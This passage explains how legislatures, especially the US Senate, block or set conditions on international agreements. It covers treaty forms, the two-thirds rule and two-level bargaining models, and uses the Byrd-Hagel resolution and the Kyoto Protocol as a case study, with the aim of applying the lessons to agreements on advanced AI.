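# How legislatures block or condition international agreements on emerging technology, from the Kyoto Protocol to advanced AI

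## How an international agreement becomes binding and where a legislature can stop it

An international agreement is a set of commitments between states that international law obliges them to keep. Governments negotiate these agreements, but in many countries the government cannot bind the state to an important one on its own. The legislature may have to approve the text, change domestic law to fit it or provide the money to carry it out, and it can refuse at each of these points. It can also act earlier by telling its country's negotiators and the foreign side which terms it will reject.

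Ratification is the formal act by which a state accepts a signed agreement as binding. Legislative pre-emption is action by a legislature, before or at ratification, that blocks an agreement its executive has negotiated or sets conditions on it. Lawyers also use "pre-emption" in a separate American dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws.

Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where the best-known case is the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 agreement that committed industrialised countries to limiting greenhouse gas emissions. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998, but no President has sent it to the Senate. An agreement to restrict the development of advanced AI would have to go through the same institutions.

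### Four legal forms

American lawyers use the word "treaty" more narrowly than international lawyers do. In international law it covers any binding agreement between states. In US practice it covers only agreements that receive the Senate's advice and consent, according to Mulligan (2023), *International Law and Agreements*, a report from Congress's non-partisan Congressional Research Service. Advice and consent means approval by two-thirds of the senators present, as Article II of the Constitution requires. Every other binding agreement is an executive agreement, which the Constitution does not mention. It is a congressional-executive agreement if ordinary legislation authorises or approves it, and a sole executive agreement if the President relies on presidential powers alone. Governments also exchange non-binding political commitments, which create no duty in international law.

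| Form | Who approves it | Majority | Force in international law | Force in US law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | The Senate; the President then ratifies | Two-thirds of senators present and voting | Binding | Self-executing provisions, which courts can enforce directly, rank with federal statutes; the rest need an implementing law |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Both houses, through a statute before or after the negotiation | Simple majority in each house | Binding | Ranks with federal statutes, subject to the same need for an implementing law |
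| Sole executive agreement | The President | No vote | Binding | Can override state law; generally yields to a federal statute on a subject that the Constitution gives to Congress |
| Non-binding instrument | The President or an agency | No vote | None, only moral and political weight | None; existing law continues to apply |

A few executive agreements rest instead on a treaty that the Senate approved earlier. One example is the arrangement on criminal jurisdiction over US forces in Japan, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1957.

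Every binding form of agreement carries the same legal obligation to other governments, but the forms differ in domestic law, where the sole executive agreement is the weakest. If the subject belongs to the President alone, such as recognising a foreign government, the agreement may stand whatever Congress thinks. Where the President's authority is uncertain, courts look at Congress's position. Congress's silence favours the agreement, and Mulligan considers it unclear whether a court would give effect to one that Congress had opposed. A recorded objection can therefore matter legally even when Congress has no vote on the agreement.

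Article II treaties are now a small minority of US agreements. The most widely cited count, from the State Department, is 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989, which means that 94 per cent of the period's binding agreements bypassed the treaty process. The count appears in The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement*, a draft chapter of the American Law Institute's summary of this field of law. In the first fifty years after the Constitution's adoption, by contrast, the US made 60 treaties and 27 executive agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023) puts treaties at less than 7 per cent of agreements since the Second World War era.

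These counts give a postal convention the same weight as an arms treaty and leave out non-binding instruments. Agreements made outside the treaty process usually still had Congress's permission. A study of the agreements of 1946 to 1972, which the American Law Institute's draft also cites, found that 88.3 per cent rested at least partly on a statute and 5.5 per cent on presidential authority alone. Some statutes gave permission in very loose terms. The Foreign Assistance Act, for instance, lets the President provide military assistance on whatever terms the President thinks will strengthen US security and promote world peace.

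No court has settled which subjects require a treaty. Opponents of NAFTA, the North American trade agreement that Congress approved by statute, argued that it needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A federal appeals court declined to decide, calling the question political. In practice the State Department chooses the form under an internal procedure that lists eight factors, including the size of the commitment for the nation as a whole, past practice and the preference of Congress.

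Congress has narrowed the choice for agreements on weapons. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, as amended, generally bars the executive from committing the United States to limit its forces or armaments in a militarily significant way except by treaty or under further legislation. The Senate has gone further when consenting to arms control treaties and declared that it will consider such limits only as treaties.

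### From mandate to signature

A negotiation starts with a mandate, the authority and aims that negotiators take into the talks. Congress can provide one by passing a law that authorises agreements in advance and sets limits on them. The CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, permits data-sharing agreements only with countries that robustly protect privacy and civil liberties. Such a law can also include an expiry date. Congress can also pass a non-binding resolution urging the President to negotiate. Such resolutions helped bring about the North Atlantic Treaty and the World Bank, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023).

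It is harder for Congress to order the President to negotiate. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, holds that Congress may not dictate the time, scope or objectives of talks. One federal appeals court agreed that Congress had overstepped when it required the Secretary of State to negotiate a convention on sea turtles. Congress has kept passing such laws, and Presidents have occasionally said they would treat them as non-binding. In trade, Congress instead offers the President a quick vote on an agreement, without amendments, if he or she follows its objectives. This procedure is called fast track, or trade promotion authority.

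The Senate once had a larger role in treaty negotiations. In August 1789 George Washington went to the Senate chamber in person to ask for advice on treaties with the Southern Indian nations. Observers reported that the visit so frustrated him that he vowed never to repeat it, and Presidents soon stopped consulting the Senate before a treaty was drafted. The Supreme Court now treats negotiation as the President's power alone. Congress can still demand information and access, but the executive may not treat the demand as binding. A 2023 law on trade with Taiwan requires daily briefings during negotiations, time to review the negotiating texts and places for a congressional advisory group in the US delegation. President Biden signed it but said the executive would treat these requirements as non-binding wherever they infringed the power to negotiate.

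Signing a treaty usually settles its text without binding the state. Most modern treaties take effect only when the parties exchange or deposit their instruments of ratification, which can be months or years later. In that interval a legislature can still object, if it knows what its government has signed. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 originally gave the State Department until 60 days after an executive agreement took effect to send it to Congress. Since September 2023 the department has had to report every month on agreements the government has signed but that are not yet in force. It must also report the more significant non-binding instruments.

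The GAO, Congress's audit agency, found in *International Commitments* (2026) that 90 of the 311 agreements and instruments the department reported between October 2023 and March 2025 were late. Congress learned of one agreement, dated 4 November 2024, about five months after it was concluded.

A legislature has the least leverage over non-binding instruments. Published examples include the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding, which the United States and Iran signed on 17 June 2026, and the multilateral Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) points out that the US State Department cited the President's constitutional powers as the only legal authority for every such instrument in its published reports up to July 2026.

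### Submission and consent

After signature, the President can often bring an executive agreement into force without returning to Congress. Exceptions include agreements covered by a report-and-wait law, which requires the executive to submit an agreement to Congress and wait for a set period. A treaty must go to the Senate, but only the President can send it there, so a President who expects defeat can prevent a vote by holding the treaty back.

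The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) describes how the Senate handles treaties. A treaty goes first to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which can report it to the full Senate favourably, unfavourably or without a recommendation, or take no action. A bill dies when a two-year Congress ends, but a treaty stays before the committee in later Congresses until the Senate disposes of it or agrees to return it to the President. If the committee has reported a treaty but the Senate has not finished considering it when the Congress ends, the treaty returns to the committee, which must report it again. Postponing a treaty indefinitely, which permanently disposes of it, takes the same two-thirds vote as approving it. This helps to explain why treaties without enough support tend to remain pending rather than be rejected.

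Senators may amend the treaty's text on the floor, but the other parties must then agree to the change. More often, senators leave the text alone and attach statements to the resolution of ratification, the document put to the final vote. A reservation limits what the United States accepts, an understanding states how it interprets a provision, and a declaration states the Senate's position on a related matter.

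Attaching any of these takes only a simple majority, so senators who lack the votes to approve a treaty may still have the votes to change its terms. The President cannot ratify the treaty without accepting those changes. The practice dates from the first treaties made under the Constitution. In 1795 the Senate consented to the Jay Treaty with Britain on condition that an article letting Britain restrict American trade with the West Indies would not apply. Britain accepted the change.

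### The two-thirds rule in numbers

The two-thirds requirement applies to senators present and voting. If all 100 vote, consent needs 67 and 34 can block it. If only 51 vote, the minimum for a quorum, 18 can block it. When *n* senators vote, the number needed to block is the first whole number above *n*/3. Attendance can decide a close vote. A treaty with 66 supporters fails if all 34 opponents vote, but passes if one of them is absent.

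Because every state has two senators, 34 senators, enough to defeat a treaty, can come from as few as 17 states. The 17 least populous, from Wyoming up to Kansas, had about 25 million residents in July 2025, based on estimates in the Census Bureau's *State Population Totals and Components of Change*. The country had about 342 million. In principle, states with a little over 7 per cent of the population could therefore defeat a treaty that every senator from the other 33 states supported. Texas alone, with 31.7 million people, has more residents than all 17 combined, as the bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population* show.

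That figure is a minimum, and the group that actually blocks a treaty is likely to represent far more people. The 17 states include reliably Democratic Vermont and Hawaii and reliably Republican Wyoming and Idaho, and it is hard to think of a treaty they would all oppose. The 34-vote threshold constrains a President more than the 7 per cent figure does, because each large party almost always holds at least 34 seats, so a treaty needs votes from both.

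A congressional-executive agreement needs only a majority in each house, but under the Senate's ordinary rules 41 senators can keep debate on a bill from closing. Using a statute instead of a treaty therefore raises the number of senators needed to block an agreement from 34 to 41, unless the law provides for a vote with limited debate. It also allows the House to block the agreement.

### Ratification, implementation, money and exit

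The President ratifies a treaty after the Senate consents to it. Consent allows ratification but doesn't require it, so a President who dislikes the Senate's conditions can decline to ratify.

Ratification binds the United States under international law, but it does not always change domestic law. Many treaty provisions are not self-executing, so American courts will not enforce them until Congress passes an implementing law. Lower courts have held or suggested that provisions which spend money, create crimes or raise revenue are never self-executing, because the Constitution reserves those powers to Congress. Since the House must also pass the implementing law, it gains a say over treaties on which it had no vote. If Congress never passes one, the United States may be in breach of the treaty while its domestic law stays the same.

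A treaty can also widen what Congress may regulate. In 1920 the Supreme Court upheld a statute that protected migratory birds under a treaty with Britain, although two lower courts had earlier ruled that similar laws intruded on the powers of the states. Some scholars argue that the ruling does not cover executive agreements. If so, the choice between a treaty and an executive agreement would matter whenever an agreement affects matters that states normally control.

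Congress can also influence an agreement through its control of funding. The dispute over whether it must pay for a treaty the Senate has approved goes back to 1796, when the House debated money for the Jay Treaty. Alexander Hamilton argued that the House had no right to refuse. James Madison, then a member of the House, replied that a House with no choice would be "the mere instrument of the will of another department". No court has settled the question.

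In several years since the late 1980s, Congress has also barred spending on any agreement that the executive failed to report on time. According to BillTrack50's *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that senators introduced in January 2026 would require the Senate's advice and consent before the country could enter or re-enter any international climate agreement, and would bar federal funds for carrying one out without that consent. AIP's *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026), the American Institute of Physics' page on the bill, lists 23 Republican co-sponsors and no Democrats.

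The Constitution sets out how the United States enters treaties but not how it leaves them. Presidents can generally abandon sole executive agreements and non-binding instruments as freely as they made them, but whether they can leave a treaty without Congress is disputed. A legislature can best control exit by setting terms when it approves an agreement, as Congress did when it authorised membership of the World Health Organization on conditions that included a year's notice of withdrawal. Congress can also cancel a treaty's domestic effect without withdrawing from it. When a statute conflicts with a self-executing treaty provision, courts apply the later of the two, so an ordinary law can override a treaty that needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The United States remains bound internationally and has to answer to its treaty partners for the breach.

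## Why a veto at home changes the deal abroad

A legislature's power to refuse an agreement affects the negotiation long before any vote. Negotiators know roughly what can pass at home, and their foreign counterparts try to find out, so both sides tend to drop terms that they expect to fail. The political scientist Robert Putnam gave the standard account in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), where he described international negotiation as a two-level game in which the same leader has to succeed at both levels. At Level I, governments bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each government's legislators, ministries and interest groups decide whether to accept it.

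In practice the two stages overlap. Leaders consult their supporters before talks start, and talks can end without a vote if leaders expect defeat. Putnam calls the second stage "ratification", by which he means any decision at home that endorses an agreement or carries it out, such as a trade union's choice to cooperate with an austerity programme. "Approval at home" is a clearer name for this wider sense.

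### Win-sets and broken promises

Putnam's central concept is the win-set, meaning all the agreements that would gain the necessary majority at home in a yes-or-no vote. A deal can succeed only if it lies in both countries' win-sets. Large win-sets are more likely to overlap, which makes agreement easier. But a large win-set also weakens a country's own negotiator, because the other side can press for more if it knows that almost anything would pass.

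The size of a win-set depends on both the voting rule and the consequences of having no agreement. At the final vote, legislators can only accept or reject the deal, so they compare it with having no agreement. Those who would lose little without an agreement will accept few deals. Putnam therefore expected relatively self-sufficient countries, such as the United States, to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains in the ones they do make.

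Small win-sets also make promises less reliable. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, when a government breaks an agreement because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, when a leader cannot deliver because approval at home fails. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators promised to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart from abroad, and a government that has changed its mind may blame its legislature.

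Involuntary defection can take both governments by surprise. On 1 March 2003 the Turkish parliament rejected an agreement that would have let 62,000 American troops cross southeastern Turkey to open a northern front against Iraq. Ships carrying 35,000 American soldiers were already waiting off the Turkish coast, as Kibris recounts in *Uncertainty and Ratification Failure* (2010).

### A worked example

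Suppose two governments are negotiating limits on a technology, and the strictness of those limits ranges from 0 (no deal) to 10. Each American legislator has an ideal point, the strictness they like best, and judges a deal by its distance from that point. A legislator whose ideal point is 2 is equally far from no deal and from a deal at 4, so they accept anything up to 4 and reject anything stricter. In general, a legislator with ideal point *x* accepts deals up to 2*x*.

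The voting rule determines whose limit matters. If all 100 senators vote on a treaty, the outcome depends on the 67th most favourable, the pivotal senator. A congressional-executive agreement needs only a simple majority, so it depends on the median legislator, if we treat the two houses as one and assume a law that limits debate. If the pivotal senator's ideal point is 2 and the median legislator's is 4, the win-set runs up to 4 for a treaty and up to 8 for a congressional-executive agreement.

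The foreign government wants strict limits and considers a deal below some minimum strictness not worth signing. If its minimum is 5, no treaty is possible, but a majority would approve a deal anywhere between 5 and 8. If its minimum is 3, a treaty is possible between 3 and 4, and a majority-approved deal is possible between 3 and 8.

The table shows who gains from the stricter rule if the negotiators settle halfway along the available range and the President's ideal point is 5. For each American, it shows how much they prefer the deal to no deal, which is the distance from their ideal point to zero minus the distance from their ideal point to the deal. For the foreign government, it shows how far the deal exceeds its minimum.

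| Foreign minimum | Rule | Possible deals | Halfway deal | Pivotal senator | Median legislator | President | Foreign government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Majority | 3 to 8 | 5.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Two-thirds | 3 to 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Majority | 5 to 8 | 6.5 | −2.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | Two-thirds | None | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the foreign minimum is 3, the two-thirds rule moves the deal from 5.5 to 3.5. The foreign government loses and the pivotal senator gains. The median legislator also gains, despite no longer making the decision, because 3.5 is closer than 5.5 to the median's ideal point of 4. This President loses, but a President whose ideal point was below 4.5, halfway between the two deals, would gain. A tighter rule at home helps a negotiator only if the negotiator wanted milder terms than the looser rule would have produced.

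When the foreign minimum is 5, the two-thirds rule leaves the President, the median legislator and the foreign government all worse off. Only legislators with ideal points below 3.25 gain, because they prefer no deal to one at 6.5.

The result also changes if opponents can keep debate on the bill open. The outcome then depends on the 60th most favourable senator, whose ideal point is between 2 and 4. If it is 3, that senator's limit is 6, and a foreign government with a minimum of 5 can still get a deal between 5 and 6.

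### When tied hands help a negotiator

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator's power often rests on "a manifest inability to make concessions and meet demands". One of his examples was an executive negotiating under a law that Congress would not reconvene in time to change. Political scientists call the general claim that a constraint at home wins better terms abroad the Schelling conjecture. American officials used the tactic in the Panama Canal negotiations, when the Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to find the treaty acceptable.

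Schelling recognised that the tactic could produce a stalemate, and later models have tried to establish when it works. Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, found that the conjecture holds only if the legislature is not too hostile to concessions. The same is true in the worked example, where the foreign minimum is 3. Lowering the pivotal senator's limit produces milder terms until the limit falls below 3, and then there is no deal.

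The other side may have a difficult legislature too. Tarar (2001) modelled two constrained negotiators in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*. If one had a high constraint and the other a low or medium one, the first did better than if neither had been constrained, and the second did worse. In the example, a foreign parliament that insisted on at least 3.8 would move the halfway treaty from 3.5 to 3.9.

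The conjecture is least reliable when either side is unsure what the legislature will accept. *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (Iida 1993) showed that the effect depends on who is unsure. If the negotiator knows what can pass and only the foreign government is uncertain, domestic constraints may or may not bring better terms, but they do not put approval at risk. If the negotiator is also uncertain, the legislature may reject the signed agreement.

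Suppose instead that neither government knows whether the pivotal senator's limit is 4 or 6, and the foreign government, with a minimum of 3, makes a final offer. An offer of 4 is sure to pass and is worth 1 to the foreign government. An offer of 6 is worth 3 if it passes. The foreign government does better on average by offering 6 if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the limit is 6. A President with an ideal point of 5 would probably sign. If the limit is really 4, the Senate rejects the treaty, although it would have approved one at 4. The senator's lower limit wins no concession because neither government knew about it.

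The other two models reach similar results. In Milner and Rosendorff's, an election leaves the executive unable to predict exactly what the legislature will do. Failure becomes more likely, and the executive has less influence over the foreign country, as the two branches' preferences move further apart, which need not match party control. Tarar found that, with incomplete information, the opposite of Schelling's prediction can occur, and delay can leave both sides worse off than if neither had been constrained. Neither result rules out an advantage from tied hands, and Iida found that a constrained negotiator may still do better on average despite the risk of rejection.

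Most of these models give legislators a single vote on a final offer. Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, instead lets them reject a deal in the hope of a better one, and assumes that failure hurts everyone. Legislators then prefer any deal to none, so the win-set includes every deal. The conjecture still holds in most cases, because the foreign government has to offer more to a patient legislature. The exceptions arise when the negotiators are very impatient and the gains are hard to divide. In one numerical example, a patient legislature reduces the two negotiators' payoffs from 9 and 10 to 8.3 and 9.7.

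Humphreys also found that a negotiator benefits when legislators take a harder line on the points in dispute with the foreign side, but not when they disagree with the negotiator on other points. On those other points, the foreign government can win the legislators over with concessions that do nothing for the negotiator.

A veto may have a different effect when legislators would be content without a deal. Tarar (2005), in *Constituencies and Preferences in International Bargaining*, found that a nationally elected president gains from being constrained, while an executive who answers to a narrower constituency may not. Humphreys traces the difference to the model's assumption that legislators get something of value if they refuse. A useful question about a proposed agreement is therefore what the legislators who can block it would lose if the talks failed.

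### What the example leaves out

In the worked example, a legislator's limit depends only on his or her ideal point, *x*. Three other quantities can move it: any extra harm the legislator expects if there is no deal (*c*), the value of anything the President offers in return for a vote (*p*), and the political benefit of denying the President a success (*b*). The limit becomes 2*x* + *c* + *p* − *b*. The pivotal senator, whose ideal point is 2, rejects a treaty at 5 but would accept it if either *c* or *p* rose to 1.

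Putnam calls the President's offers side payments. The Carter White House, for example, offered public works projects to win wavering senators' votes for the Panama Canal treaty. An offer matters only if it changes a deciding vote, so a small concession to an undecided senator can achieve more than a large one that benefits the whole country.

In arms control, the concessions a President makes to win ratification are often military. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) argues that Presidents with a reputation for favouring disarmament have to concede more to win the Senate's approval. Most senators cannot judge whether the adversary will comply, and a President who wants to cut weapons anyway might sign even if the adversary were likely to cheat, so the signature alone does not reassure them. They rely instead on a better-informed and more sceptical colleague, who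 can ask for something in return for an endorsement. The paper's model implies that the endorsement is still informative when everyone knows the President made concessions to get it, because the sceptic would demand more to endorse a dangerous treaty.

President Obama secured the New START nuclear treaty with Russia in 2010 by agreeing to a major modernisation of the American nuclear arsenal, and the Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26. President George W. Bush's treaty of 2002 had passed by 94 to 0 without comparable concessions. This pair and the SALT agreements of the 1970s are a small sample, and the treaties differed in more than the President who signed them. If a President wins approval for a treaty by increasing weapons it does not cover, the total reduction is smaller than the cuts in the treaty.

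The quantity *b* accounts for legislators who care who negotiated the deal. A senator with an ideal point of 2 who values the President's defeat at 1 accepts deals up to 3, as does a senator with an ideal point of 1.5 and no partisan motive. Kreps and colleagues note that in their model, too, hawkishness and partisan bias produce identical behaviour, so a vote against a treaty does not show which of them caused it.

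Opinions at home can also change during the talks. At the 1978 Bonn economic summit, West Germany agreed to extra public spending and tax cuts worth 1 per cent of national income, and the United States agreed to free domestic oil prices. Putnam found that a minority inside each government already wanted these measures and used the foreign demand to overcome opponents at home. Foreign pressure can cause a backlash, though, and Putnam thought this more likely when the pressure comes from an adversary. Publicity can shrink a win-set by drawing in people who are less worried about failing to reach an agreement.

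Division at home can also help a negotiator in ways that a single scale does not show. Putnam imagines two deals, A and B. Suppose 45 per cent of constituents would accept only A, 45 per cent only B, and 10 per cent either. Each deal then has 55 per cent support, so the negotiator can sign whichever one the other side prefers. If instead 90 per cent would accept only A, the negotiator could not get B ratified. This advantage depends on majority rule, since neither deal would reach two-thirds in the divided country.

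Finally, the President can refuse a deal that the legislature would pass. Putnam cites evidence that about 80 per cent of the Senate and the American public favoured the 1919 Treaty of Versailles with reservations attached, and that Britain and France would have accepted those reservations, but Woodrow Wilson would not. So the range of possible deals is often narrower than the overlap between the two win-sets.

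### Why a legislature declares its terms early

Legislators who wait until the final vote can only accept or reject the treaty the negotiators bring home. In the worked example, the negotiators could present a treaty at 4, which is no better for the pivotal senator than having none. If the senator had announced a limit of 3 beforehand and both governments had believed it, they would have settled at 3. An early declaration can also prevent accidental failures like the one above, where the foreign government guessed that the limit was 6. The Senate declared its terms this way before the 1997 Kyoto talks.

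However, every legislator has a reason to understate how much they would accept. A senator with an ideal point of 4 would accept anything up to 8 but does best by announcing a limit of 4, the deal they most want. An honest senator with an ideal point of 2 would announce the same limit, so the governments can't tell the two apart.

Kibris modeled this with an executive who is unsure of the legislature's preferences and legislators who can send any message without penalty. A declaration then conveys no information, so the governments negotiate on their prior beliefs, and the agreement may fail at home. The result depends on strong assumptions, including that a single group of legislators decides and that every position within a range is equally likely. In an earlier model by Steven Matthews, of bargaining between a policymaker and an official with a veto, messages could convey a little information.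 Kibris also found that a cautious executive signs agreements closer to the status quo, which are less likely to fail. Legislators who are more hawkish than their executive therefore prefer a cautious one.

A legislature's declaration is easier to believe if a false one would have consequences for the legislators or if others can check it. Congress can write its terms into a statute, which it would have to amend before accepting anything else. A recorded vote is a weaker commitment, but senators who later change their position may have to explain why to voters. A letter signed by 34 senators shows enough opposition to block a treaty, as long as none of them changes sides.

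A legislator can also deliver the message in person. Before the Bonn summit, President Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to convince the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, that Congress would never allow an immediate end to oil price controls but could accept one by 1981. According to Putnam, the most useful impression a negotiator can give is that the proposed deal will certainly pass but one slightly better for the foreign side will not.

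Even a credible declaration does not oblige legislators to approve a deal that meets it. Kreps and colleagues note that a senator whose endorsement matters cannot convincingly promise not to ask for more once the President has signed. Legislators polled in advance may also answer strategically if they know that negotiators will act on the results, a problem Iida examined in *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games* (1996).

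A legislature that sets firm terms early can also rule out agreements it would have approved. Suppose Congress passed a law forbidding any deal above 3, and the foreign government's minimum turned out to be 3.5. The talks would fail, even though the pivotal senator would have preferred a treaty at 3.5 to none.

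## Resolutions and letters before signature

Legislators can declare their terms early by voting on a non-binding resolution or, less formally, by signing a letter. The best-documented example is US Senate Resolution 98, which passed 95 to 0 in July 1997 and stated the Senate's terms for the climate agreement that governments were about to conclude in Kyoto. It is usually called Byrd-Hagel after its sponsors, West Virginia Democrat Robert Byrd and Nebraska Republican Chuck Hagel. Five months later, American negotiators accepted a text that did not meet the Senate's main condition.

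### The Berlin Mandate

The disagreement went back to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a 1992 treaty in which industrialised countries set a voluntary goal of returning their greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. President George H. W. Bush signed it in June 1992 and the Senate approved it that October (Foreign Service Journal, 2017). The parties accepted "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle that put most of the burden on richer countries, which the treaty lists as Annex I parties. The other parties, including China, India, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea, counted as developing countries.

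Most industrialised countries were soon on course to miss the voluntary aim. In April 1995 the parties met in Berlin and agreed to negotiate a stronger treaty by the end of 1997. Under this Berlin Mandate, industrialised countries would take on tighter commitments for the years after 2000 and developing countries would take on no new ones. The Clinton administration accepted it. *Why the United States did not become a party to the Kyoto Protocol* (Hovi, Sprinz and Bang, 2010) reports that only a month earlier, members of a House committee had asked for assurances that the United States would not sign a treaty that left out major emitters. In July 1996 the administration went further and announced that it favoured legally binding targets.

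Two years before the Senate voted, the American government had agreed that the talks would exclude the commitment the Senate later insisted on.

### The two conditions

Byrd introduced the resolution on 12 June 1997 with 45 co-sponsors from both parties, according to the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 98* (1997). He argued that developing countries would emit more than industrialised ones by 2015, and that factories would move to wherever limits did not apply. Hagel said that if senators waited for a finished text, it would be too late for them to advise the President as well as consent. Larry Craig, a Republican from Idaho, complained that the administration had settled its position at Berlin in the early hours of the last day without consulting Congress.

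The resolution expressed "the sense of the Senate", an opinion with no legal force. In it the senators held that the United States should not sign any agreement under the climate convention, at Kyoto "or thereafter", that would do either of two things:

- require new emission limits from industrialised countries, unless it also contained "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries within the same compliance period; or
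- seriously harm the US economy.

They also asked that any agreement needing the Senate's consent come with an explanation of the laws and regulations required to carry it out and a detailed analysis of its costs.

These terms applied to signature, a step on which the Senate has no vote. Anyone could check the first condition by reading the finished text. The second was much vaguer because the senators did not say how much harm counted as serious or who would measure it. Estimates of job losses in the debate ran from 250,000 to almost 2 million. The administration had promised its own economic analysis for more than a year and then, that July, abandoned its model. A draft study for the Energy Department suggested that the two conditions were connected. It found that limits on six heavy industries would mostly move output, jobs and emissions to countries outside the agreement.

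The full Senate debated the resolution for two hours on 25 July. By then it had 65 sponsors, nearly twice the 34 senators needed to block a treaty. All 95 senators present voted for it; four Democrats and one Republican were absent. The final version, printed in the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), added a request that Senate leaders appoint a bipartisan group to monitor the talks.

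### Why 95 senators could vote for it

Senators voted the same way whether or not they wanted a climate treaty. John Kerry, a Democrat from Massachusetts, called the sponsors a "strange hybrid" and pointed out that some of them rejected the science altogether. Their speeches also show that they read the main condition differently.

| Senator | Attitude to a climate treaty | View of the developing-country condition |
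|---|---|---|
| Robert Byrd (Democrat) | Wanted one that included developing countries | Their commitments must be binding and start in the same period, but could be smaller |
| John Kerry (Democrat) | Wanted one | Poorer countries acting in good faith could take some years longer |
| Joseph Lieberman (Democrat) | Wanted one | Industrialised countries could cut first, if developing countries accepted targets before the period ended |
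| Chuck Hagel (Republican) | Doubted the need for one | All countries must accept legally binding limits |
| Mitch McConnell (Republican) | Feared for coal and manufacturing jobs | Countries should have the same emission levels and timetables |
| Jon Kyl (Republican) | Objected to binding limits | Too weak, because developing countries could meet the timetable with easy targets |
| James Inhofe (Republican) | Would vote against the treaty in any case | The resolution did not go far enough |

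Byrd gave the fullest explanation of the phrase "within the same compliance period". He told two senators who were uneasy about the wording that developing countries would not have to make identical cuts. Each would instead make binding commitments "of a pace and kind consistent with their industrialization", and he said a promise to negotiate later would not be enough.

Kerry and Lieberman still thought the condition was compatible with the Berlin Mandate. In the last minutes of the debate, Byrd said that the two were inconsistent and that he had meant them to be, and Kerry corrected himself. Byrd and Hagel also disagreed about emissions trading, which the resolution does not mention. Such trading lets a country that exceeds its limit buy allowances from one that stays below. Byrd thought negotiators might explore it, while Hagel opposed it in any form.

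After the vote, negotiators could therefore be almost certain that a treaty without developing-country commitments would fail. But the resolution's wording was broad enough to win a unanimous vote, so they could not tell whether a treaty with modest commitments, of the sort Byrd described, would get 67 votes. In terms of the previous section's model, the senators had ruled out part of the scale without revealing the pivotal senator's limit.

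### From Kyoto to rejection

On 22 October 1997 President Clinton announced that the American position for Kyoto was to return US emissions to 1990 levels by about 2010 and to seek "meaningful participation" by developing countries. That week one of his negotiators, Mark Hambley, told delegates in Bonn that the proposal was fully consistent with the Berlin Mandate and put no new substantive commitments on developing countries for now. Hagel read Hambley's words to the Senate the next day and said the position failed both conditions (Congressional Record, 1997).

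Six members of the Senate's monitoring group went to Kyoto: Hagel (the chair), Kerry, Lieberman, John Chafee, Max Baucus and Mike Enzi. They joined the US delegation and questioned the negotiators, but the administration still decided what to accept. Byrd assessed the result in a Senate speech in January 1998 (Congressional Record, 1998). The United States had agreed to cut its emissions to 7 per cent below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. The administration put the real cut at about 3 per cent once it applied the protocol's technical provisions, but Byrd had seen no analysis to support that figure. Even so, he said, emissions would have to be more than 30 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been.

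Byrd praised the negotiators for securing emissions trading, credits for cleaner projects in developing countries, and the right to buy allowances from Russia, whose emissions had fallen with its economy. He also credited them with resisting a European demand for a 15 per cent cut and obtaining an exemption for fuel used in multilateral military operations under the United Nations.

China and the Group of 77, the main alliance of developing countries, refused any binding commitment, so the protocol clearly failed the first condition. Byrd said it met neither condition, but his evidence on economic harm was weaker. The administration had still not produced a full analysis, and he told senators to withhold judgement on the target until it did.

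Byrd advised Clinton not to sign yet. He argued that if Clinton signed a protocol he had himself criticised, developing countries might conclude that the United States would accept the existing terms, and they might become more stubborn. Byrd expected later meetings to produce a better text.

At the next conference, in Buenos Aires in November 1998, President Carlos Menem announced that Argentina would voluntarily accept a binding emissions target, and the United States signed the protocol within 24 hours. American officials had tried and failed to interest China and others in voluntary targets. They then spent a year helping Argentina design one. A former Clinton official later told Hovi and colleagues that there was no point in sending the protocol to the Senate without commitments from the main developing countries, and the administration never sent it.

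In March 2001 President George W. Bush announced that he opposed the Kyoto Protocol because it exempted 80 per cent of the world and would seriously harm the American economy. His objections matched the two conditions in the Senate's 1997 resolution, and he cited the 95 to 0 vote for it as proof of a consensus against the protocol. The other parties went ahead without the United States, and the protocol took effect in 2005 after Russia ratified it in 2004.

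### Why negotiators accepted a text that failed

The simplest version of Putnam's theory predicts that governments negotiate only agreements that can pass at home, so the United States should not have accepted the Kyoto Protocol. To find out why it did, Hovi and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had taken part in the climate talks or observed them closely: nine Germans, eight Norwegians and nine Americans. Most of the interviews took place in 2008. The researchers first asked an open question, then read out three possible explanations, each of which drops one assumption of the theory, and asked for comments.

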